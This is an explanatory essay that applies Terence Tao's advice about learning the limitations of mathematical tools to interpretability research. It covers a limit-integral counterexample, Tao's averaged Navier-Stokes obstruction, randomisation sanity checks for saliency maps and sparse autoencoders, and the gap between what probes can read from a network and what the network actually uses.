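# Terence Tao's advice to learn the limitations of your tools, applied to interpretability methods

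## What does Tao advise, and why do mathematicians study how methods fail?

Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, has long published career advice for students and younger researchers. In one item, headed "Learn the limitations of your tools", he advises researchers to know when a technique fails as well as when it works.

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, work inside. Many of its techniques return a plausible-looking answer whether or not the answer is right. Tao wrote his advice for mathematicians and doesn't mention neural networks, so the comparison with interpretability is not his. But mathematicians have studied how methods fail for much longer than interpretability researchers have, and some of their habits carry over quite directly.

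### The advice

Tao's *On requests for career advice*, a single undated page on UCLA's website, makes the point that knowing what your tools cannot do matters just as much as knowing what they can. Tao wrote a doctoral thesis in 1996 and mentions on the page still learning surprising things ten years later, so the page is probably from around 2006. A notice at the top calls it obsolete and links to a newer version on Tao's blog, where each piece of advice has its own page. Kaj Sotala's *Rationality advice from Terry Tao*, a forum post that collects several of the blog pages, sums up the newer version of this advice in one line that makes the same point.

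Tao observes that mathematics courses and research papers concentrate on techniques that work, so students learn what a tool has achieved but much less about where it fails. The main result is wasted time, because someone who does not know that a tool fails on a certain kind of problem can spend months on a strategy that was "doomed from the start" instead of looking for a different tool or problem.

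Part of Tao's advice is to learn counterexamples, which are specific cases where a plausible general claim is false, and model situations simple enough to analyse completely. A researcher can then test a new argument on a few familiar cases in an afternoon before committing to the real problem.

Obstructions, which are features of a problem that a given technique cannot get past however skilfully someone uses it, take more work to collect. Tao asks researchers to learn which obstructions a tool can handle and which it has "no hope of resolving". Without that knowledge, a researcher whose attempt fails may not be able to tell whether they used the tool clumsily and should try again with more care, or met an obstruction that more care won't overcome.

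It also helps to know the alternatives to a favourite tool, and what each gains and loses. In a companion item, Tao suggests learning this about an unfamiliar technique by finding the simplest case in which it does something non-trivial and working out why it works there.

Tao warns that a user needs to understand a tool much better if it seems like a "magic wand", solving problems mysteriously and leaving no other way to reach or comprehend the solution. The tool may be sound, but a user who doesn't know why it works can't tell where it will fail and has no other method to check its answer against.

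In another item on the same page, "Be sceptical of your own work", Tao recommends asking what else a method would prove when it solves a problem almost effortlessly and you cannot see why. If the same steps would also prove a stronger statement that is known to be false, the method contains a flaw, even if nobody has found it yet. Suppose a proof that a certain curve has a well-defined slope at some point uses only the fact that the curve is unbroken. The same proof would apply to Karl Weierstrass's nineteenth-century example of an unbroken curve with no slope anywhere, so the proof is wrong, although the original curve may well have a slope. Tao also suggests looking for a counterexample before trying to prove an ambitious claim. If the search fails, whatever blocked it is a clue to what a real proof would have to use.

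### A small counterexample

In calculus, for example, mathematicians often have a sequence of functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and want to find the limit of the areas under them. Finding the limit of the functions first and then taking the area under it doesn't always give the same result.

Let fₙ equal n at every point strictly between 0 and 1/n, and 0 everywhere else. Its graph is a rectangle of height n and width 1/n, so its area (its integral) is 1 for every n. Now fix a point x and follow the values there. At x = 0.01 they run 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, and from n = 100 onwards they are all 0, because the rectangle has become too narrow to reach x. The same happens sooner or later at every positive x, and at all other points the value is 0 throughout. So the functions tend to 0 at every point:

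- limit of the integrals: lim ∫ fₙ = 1
- integral of the limit: ∫ lim fₙ = 0

The dominated convergence theorem is the standard tool for swapping a limit and an integral. It permits the swap if a single function g, with a finite integral, satisfies |fₙ(x)| ≤ g(x) for every n and every x. No such g exists for these rectangles. Any g that satisfies the inequality must be at least k between 1/(k+1) and 1/k, for every k = 1, 2, 3, …. That strip has width 1/k − 1/(k+1), so it adds at least 1/(k+1) to the integral of g. The total is at least 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without bound.

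Changing the rectangles' height from n to √n is enough to satisfy the theorem's hypothesis, because they then all fit under the curve 1/√x, whose integral from 0 to 1 is 2. The theorem therefore allows the limit and the integral to be swapped, which gives a limiting area of 0. This matches the direct calculation, since the areas are 1/√n, which tend to 0.

For the original rectangles, Fatou's lemma can be used instead. It needs no dominating function, only functions that are never negative, but it concludes only that the integral of the limit is no larger than the limit of the integrals. Here that gives 0 ≤ 1, which is true but not very informative. As for the sceptical test, anyone who remembers the rectangles can immediately reject an argument that swaps limit and integral based on pointwise convergence alone, because the same argument would prove that 0 equals 1 for this sequence.

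### The averaged Navier-Stokes equation

The same reasoning applies to research problems. The Navier-Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids with friction, such as water or air. For most of a century mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, which is called blow-up. With units chosen to make the viscosity 1, the equation is ∂ₜu = Δu + B(u,u), where u is the velocity, Δu is the smoothing effect of viscosity, and B(u,u) describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, including the effect of pressure. The term B moves energy around without creating any. This gives the energy identity, which states that the kinetic energy at any later time, plus what viscosity has removed by then, equals the kinetic energy at the start.

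An obvious way to try to prove smoothness is to combine the energy identity with standard estimates, which are inequalities that limit the size of B(u,u) in terms of u. This works if the initial motion is small enough or if the viscosity is strengthened. Experts had informal reasons to think it could not work in general, and Tao (2014) proved this in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*. He replaced B with a carefully weighted average of rotated, rescaled and filtered copies of itself. The altered equation still satisfies the energy identity and, up to changes in the constants, the standard estimates. Tao then constructed a smooth starting state from which this equation's solution blows up.

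The difficulty was moving energy to finer and finer scales before viscosity dissipated it. In a simpler model, energy starts leaking to the next scale before it has all arrived at the current one, so it spreads out and viscosity dissipates it. Tao designed interactions that behave like a chain of electrical circuits, each of which holds its energy briefly and then passes it on abruptly.

The energy identity and the standard estimates therefore cannot by themselves prove that real flows stay smooth, because the same proof would apply to the altered equation, where the conclusion is false. Any strategy that fails to distinguish the two equations is, in the paper's phrase, "doomed to failure". This does not rule out arguments that use some finer property of the true equation, and Tao pointed to existing partial results that seemed to use one. Like other obstructions of this kind, the theorem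 discredits a line of argument without settling whether real flows stay smooth.

The conclusion has since turned out to be false as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, found by its AI system, that a fluid starting from rest under a smooth outside force can blow up while its energy stays finite. The accompanying paper, OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), settles the question as the Clay Mathematics Institute had posed it for a million-dollar prize, and cites Tao's averaged equation among earlier work. Tao's 2014 paper concerned fluids with no outside force. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using AI heavily, proved blow-up in that case too, as Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both proofs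 come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. So anyone still trying to derive smoothness from the energy identity after 2014 was trying to prove something false, and could have learned from Tao's paper that the method would fail twelve years before anyone knew that smoothness itself was false.

These results are also a modern version of the magic wand. Alpöge and Buckmaster had earlier proved blow-up for some simpler fluid equations, again with AI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the first machine-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". The pair had a computer-checked version by late August but still spent the following weeks trying to make it readable. Tao discussed that work in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*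 (2026), where he described solving such problems as "only a proxy goal" and mathematical understanding as the primary one. Readers can be certain that a proof is correct without understanding why it works or what else it might be used for.

### Neural networks and claims about them

Trained neural networks raise a similar difficulty, though not with the same certainty. A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. A simple layer computes each new number by multiplying the incoming numbers by weights, adding the products, and applying a fixed rule, such as replacing any negative result with 0. For example, if the weights are 2 and −1, incoming numbers of 3 and 1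 give a sum of 5, which the layer passes on unchanged. Incoming numbers of 1 and 3 give −1, so the layer passes on 0.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes internally while processing an input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once the network is trained. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible label of a photograph or, in a language model, for each possible next word.

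A network's weights usually start out random. A training program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a great many times. No person chooses the individual weights, so there is no design to consult afterwards. A researcher can read every weight and activation and still not know whether the network labelled a photograph "boat" because of the hull or because of the water around it.

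An interpretability method produces a claim about what a trained network computes or relies on, such as that the water mattered more than the hull, or that a certain layer keeps track of whether a sentence is in the past tense. Such claims can be false, and checking them is harder than checking an argument about limits. We know that the rectangles have area 1, but an interpretability researcher seldom knows the right answer in advance. The researcher can still set up cases in which a sound method would have to behave in a particular way, and see whether it does.

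The most basic check is whether a method's output depends on what the network learned. Some methods produce saliency maps, which are pictures marking the parts of an input said to matter for the output. If a researcher replaces the learned weights with random ones and the map hardly changes, the map did not describe anything the network had learned. This is close to Tao's sceptical test, because a method that explains a random network just as convincingly proves too much.

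A method that passes may still show only that the network contains some information, not that the network uses it. This problem is clearest with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's activations. A probe can predict the property accurately even if that information plays no part in producing the network's output.

Researchers can test more directly whether a network uses certain information by intervening on its activations. In activation patching, they replace activations from one input with those from another and measure how the output changes. A change shows that these activations can affect the output. They may not have the same effect when the network runs normally, because the replacement may put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

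## Would the method explain a random network just as well?

A saliency map can look like an explanation even if it doesn't depend on what the network learned. For example, a map might highlight the bird in a photograph that a network labels "junco". But the bird is also the most conspicuous thing in the photograph, so a method that ignored the network might highlight it too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by destroying what a network had learned and checking whether the maps changed. Their results discredited some popular methods. Later work supports a narrower reading of those results, and researchers have applied the idea to newer tools for studying language models.

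### Gradients and guided backpropagation

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of S, the score that the network gives to a label. The map assigns each pixel xᵢ the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass, from the score to the pixels, computes all these derivatives. It multiplies by the weights and blocks the signal at any unit whose output was 0, because a tiny change in that unit's input leaves its output at 0.

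Guided backpropagation adds one rule, which is to block negative signals as well. The resulting maps look cleaner, but the rule throws away information about the network. Take two pixels and two units, h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), with score S = 3h₁ − h₂. If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both units are active, and the two maps are:

- gradient: 3·(2, −1) − 1·(1, 1) = (5, −4)
- guided backpropagation: 3·(2, −1) = (6, −3), because the signal reaching h₂ is −1 and the rule blocks it

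If the weight on h₂ changes from −1 to −10, the score falls from 11 to −25 and the gradient becomes (−4, −13), but the guided map is still (6, −3). The map still depends on the other weights, so we can't infer from this example how insensitive the method is in a real network.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues measured this in Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and in smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes). In the cascading version of their weight test, they replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers, then those in the next layer down too, and so on until no learned weights remained. For Inception this took 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, and got similar results.

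They used several measures to compare the maps before and after. Rank correlation orders the pixels by importance and is 1 if two maps agree on the order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it with and without the signs of the pixel values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch, and another measure compares the directions of their edges.

Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which marks coarse regions using the network's last convolutional layer. The paper counts both methods as passing, although on Inception GradCAM's SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the methods that failed. The methods that failed were guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Their maps showed no change, however much of the network was random.

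Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image, usually all zeros, to the real image, then multiplies the average at each pixel by the difference between the two images. The junco was still visible in the map after several blocks of Inception were randomised, and the rank correlation with the original map, ignoring signs, also showed a resemblance. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, so the new map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted for the label and which against it. The bird stayed visible because of the multiplication. For example, the black background of an MNIST digit is all zeros, so the map is zero there whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit always shows.

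For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained networks until they reproduced over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. Gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label, and a viewer could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

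Edge detectors, classical image-processing routines that mark sharp changes in brightness, help to explain why. They use no network or training data, so they cannot explain any network's decision, but their output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those of guided backpropagation. The paper works through a network that applies a single 3×3 filter across the image and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at a pixel is then a sum of filter weights, one for each nearby position where the response was positive. Across an even patch of sky, the pattern of positive responses is the same everywhere, and so is the gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. Tao's sceptical test is meant to expose this kind of flaw.

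### What a pass or a failure establishes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may have caused the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network should mark the digit, but a map for a random network may mark it too, because random layers preserve much of an image's structure. The two maps would then agree even if the method worked perfectly. ImageNet photographs often show a single centred object, so they could cause the same problem.

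In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher examines. Yona and Greenfeld therefore make the task explicit. Write E(x; M) for the map that a method produces for image x and network M, Mₜ for a network trained on task t, and M′ for a random network. The effect of training on the map is then

Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x),

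a sum over all the tasks T that image x could have come from. The original experiments included only the standard task for each dataset, where the difference may be small for reasons that have nothing to do with the method.

Guided backpropagation passed on the tasks they built to avoid this. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Its map for an intact digit looked quite different from the random network's. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, if any. Each network's map marked the object it was trained to identify. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's map marked the espresso, while the random network's marked both.

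These results are example maps for the reader to judge by eye, and they do not address the label test. They refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. But with an ordinary photograph of one bird, the map might well look the same for a random network, so it is poor evidence about what the network learned, whether the problem lies in the method or the photograph.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the scoring and the randomisation itself. SSIM contains the factor

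(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of corresponding patches in the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a constant. If a method returned fresh random noise each time, the covariance would average zero and the factor would be small. So pure noise, which explains nothing, gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are rather noisy, which helps to explain why gradient maps do so well on this measure.

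Randomising from the top down also leaves much of the signal intact. If the lower layers ignore part of a photograph, such as the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. If the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, then by a theorem in the paper, the chance that random weights let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 labels remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore also stay partly the same. This defence is weaker at the end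 of the cascade, where no learned layers remain and the guided backpropagation maps still had not changed.

Binder and colleagues also compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map marked as most important and measuring how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation beat both plain and integrated gradients, although it ranked below both under randomisation. Blurring produces unnatural images, so this test isn't decisive either. They accept that a map should respond when the weights change, but they recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass.

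Failing the test shows that, for this network and this kind of image, the map would have looked much the same if the network had learned nothing. That is a good reason not to use the method to debug this network, but it doesn't show that the method always ignores the weights. Passing the test establishes less, because a method that outputs random noise would also pass.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that assign importance to parts of an input, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the checks necessary but not sufficient. They list the results separately from each method's mathematical properties because the results depend on the software, the network and the dataset.

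*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adds a measure of the backward calculation itself. It treats the calculation as a probability distribution over routes from the output back to the input, and scores the difference between two distributions from 0 (identical) to 1 (no shared routes). In one image classifier, maps from the paper's basic method had a rank correlation of 0.45 (ignoring sign) with the originals after full randomisation, the highest of all the methods compared. But the distance between the route distributions before and after randomisation was about as large as between two unrelated random networks. Changing the weights had changed the calculation, but the method lost that difference when it condensed the calculation into a map. The map is therefore no more reliable for the user, who sees only the map.

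### Sparse autoencoders

The same doubts apply to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to look for concepts inside language models. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few of them at once. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients zⱼ, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ, where each dⱼ is a learned direction. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping the number of non-zero coefficients low. Each position in the list is called a latent, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

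Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest equivalent of the weight test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models and on copies with random weights, and found that in many settings another language model could describe the latents from both about equally well. They also found that latents from trained networks became more abstract in later layers, while those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words or word fragments, so they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing real.

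Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool and left the network alone. They trained ordinary SAEs on language models and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- Frozen decoder: the directions dⱼ are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each latent. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.
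- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

They scored these SAEs on several standard measures. For interpretability, a language model writes a description of each latent, and a second copy uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of the passages do, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other text, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can recognise the concept from that latent alone. Causal editing copies latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris, such as which language is spoken there.

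The paper's headline is that the handicapped versions match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single version achieves all three. The interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing figure from the frozen decoder. The full scores for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, are less even:

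| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

(Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.)

The frozen decoder comes close on probing but does much worse on editing. Its directions are not entirely arbitrary, because the researchers drew them to fit the overall statistics of real activations. Its probing score was 0.67 when they drew the directions uniformly instead. "Match" is too strong a word, because fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing across all the models and layers tested.

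Some of the smaller gaps could be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE five times with different random seeds. Two single scores on this kind of probing would have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which should lower the threshold somewhat. For interpretability, Chanin puts the threshold at 0.016, so the trained SAE's small lead there may well be real.

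The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. The minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, so a direction of length 1 can consist of 0.8 of its random starting direction plus 0.6 of something entirely learned. To match a true feature exactly, a direction would have to start with a similarity of at least 0.8 to it, and Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the random directions doing so for a given feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. But a direction that starts at right angles to the feature can still turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, which might be enough for a latent to respond to the right texts. The result with a tighter limit is better evidence for their argument than the headline comparison. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduced the learned part to about 0.31, and the editing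 score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

This experiment tests something different from the weight test, because the language model was fully trained throughout. A random direction in a trained network's activations can still pick up something that the network learned. With over 70,000 latents, some will also line up with almost any concept by chance. The handicapped SAEs' high scores therefore show that a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's meaningful features, but they don't show that the network lacks such features.

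A test on artificial data, where the right answer is known, gives more direct evidence that SAEs can miss real features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations of 100 numbers each by adding together about 20 of 3,200 known random directions. They tested four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and set to use 20. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 43%.

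When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. The other three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3 of 3,200. With so many directions in a 100-dimensional space, an SAE can rebuild an activation fairly well from the wrong ones. TopK did not keep this advantage on Gemma, where its handicapped versions again scored close to the trained one.

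Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so they recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the three handicapped versions and report the gap on each measure separately.

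## If information can be read from a network, does the network use it?

Sparse probing, one of the measures used to score SAEs, is a variant of ordinary probing, which is older and simpler. Researchers run a trained network, without changing its weights, on inputs they have labelled for some property, such as the tense of the main verb. They record the activations at one layer and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from them. They then measure the probe's accuracy on new inputs.

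Belinkov's (2021) review *Probing Classifiers* treats this accuracy as an estimate of how much information the activations carry about the property. The accuracy depends on the network, the probe and the probe's training data, but not on what the network later does with the activations, because the procedure doesn't use the network's output. High accuracy therefore shows a correlation between the activations and the property, although researchers have often taken it as evidence of how the network does its task.

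Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. They built it to study interventions, but it illustrates the problem with probes just as well. It takes in a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines them into an output y:

- hidden values: (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)
- output: y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

A probe on h₁ predicts x perfectly, but changing h₁ has no effect on the output. A probe on h₂ can't predict x because h₂ is always 0, yet raising h₂ by 1 would raise the output by 2. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of h₁ disconnected and that of h₂ dormant. Only h₃ both carries x and affects the output. A linear probe on all three units wouldn't single out h₃, because it predicts x perfectly with any weights (a, b, c) where a + c = 1. It can therefore rely on h₁, h₃ or any mixture of the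 two.

### Control tasks and random networks

A probe can also score well by learning the property on its own, rather than reading it from the network. If the activations identify each word, the probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun, whether or not the network represents nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only predict them by memorising. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

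They probed the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and can memorise almost anything, so its score is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but its selectivity was higher (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have its small lead in accuracy because words are easier to identify from it.

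*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, objected to the design of the random control task. In English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal probe for the task is then a lookup table, which makes the task rather unlike language. The paper proposed a different baseline, though Belinkov reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent.

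High selectivity does not show that a network uses the property a probe finds. A linear probe on h₁ recovers x perfectly and could not fit random labels for many different inputs, so it is highly selective, but the output does not depend on h₁. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes selectivity as the way to tell whether a representation really encodes a property.

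Another baseline is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The neuroscientists deliberately ran a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for the number.

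The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested many combinations of its activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, as one in twenty would by chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove these. A probe on the random activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing, and the correction would not remove that result. Random layers still give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in bad reviews.

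To allow for this, the researchers compared probes on the real BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (100 + 1),

so the smallest possible value is about 0.01. For sentiment, every layer of the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. This doesn't mean that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already present in the words, and the comparison measures what the trained layers add.

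*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error: the result would change with another sample or random seed, or it depends on uncorrected multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A linear probe, for example, may miss information that the network stores in a nonlinear form.
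- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, like the probes that read x from h₁ or from h₃.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can decode a concept and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch. Standard statistics deals with estimation error, and random networks expose many mismatches. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because more data of the same kind doesn't help. In its example, two internal units A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A or only B predicts every output correctly. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, but the B-only explanation predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead refutes the A-only explanation in the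 same way.

Researchers can be misled even without training a probe. They often interpret a neuron as they would an SAE latent, from the texts that activate it most strongly. As Makelov and colleagues recount, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that this method can give conflicting interpretations of the same BERT neuron on different datasets. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the top examples show whichever is most prominent in the texts the researcher searched. The examples from each dataset may look convincing by themselves. Researchers call an explanation an interpretability illusion when it looks well supported but doesn't describe what the network computes.

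### Information the network does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network stores information that is useless for its task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help to choose the answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using sentences in which it varied.

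The probes did about equally well. For one design, which averages activations over the words of a sentence, accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been constant in training and 82.9% when it had not, against 50% for guessing. When the probes predicted whether the subject or the object was singular or plural, accuracy also differed by less than a percentage point. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising verbs, because the words that indicated tense in the test sentences did not occur in the probes' training sentences.

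One reason is that the networks started with word embeddings, lists of numbers that another program had already learned for each word from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, which was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

The automatic labels in the past-tense dataset agreed with the standard ones only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, a or b, and inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less of this useless information, so networks may keep it partly because they have spare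 capacity.

### Removing the information

If a network uses a property, removing the property from its activations should change what it does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this into a test:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For a single direction v of length 1, this replaces the activation h with h − (h·v)v, which has no component along v.
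3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until a probe does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how its output changes.

The three-unit network shows why the repetition matters. If the first probe reads x from h₁, removing that direction turns (x, 0, x) into (0, 0, x), and the output is still x. A researcher who stopped here would conclude that the network does not use x. A second probe would find x in h₃, and removing that direction too would make the output 0.

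Elazar and colleagues applied the test to the last layer of BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before the removal, its accuracy was about 94%. They also removed the same number of random directions for comparison, since removing any directions might lower accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
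|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

The network appears to rely heavily on part of speech. Removing information about where phrases start does no harm, even though a probe can find that information quite well. We can conclude little from the result for grammatical relations, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 does nearly as much damage. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

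In these runs BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at about 57%, and removing part-of-speech information lowered it to 33%. The loss was concentrated in grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and". Removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions, so "hardly used" is more accurate than "not used" in this setting.

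The method removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers evidently recovered most of the information from what was left. So if the output doesn't change after a removal, the network may still use the property in a form that the probes missed.

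Removing a property can also remove other information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use features that merely correlate with a property, even if the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. Using both kinds of feature can separate the training examples by a wider margin, which standard training methods favour.

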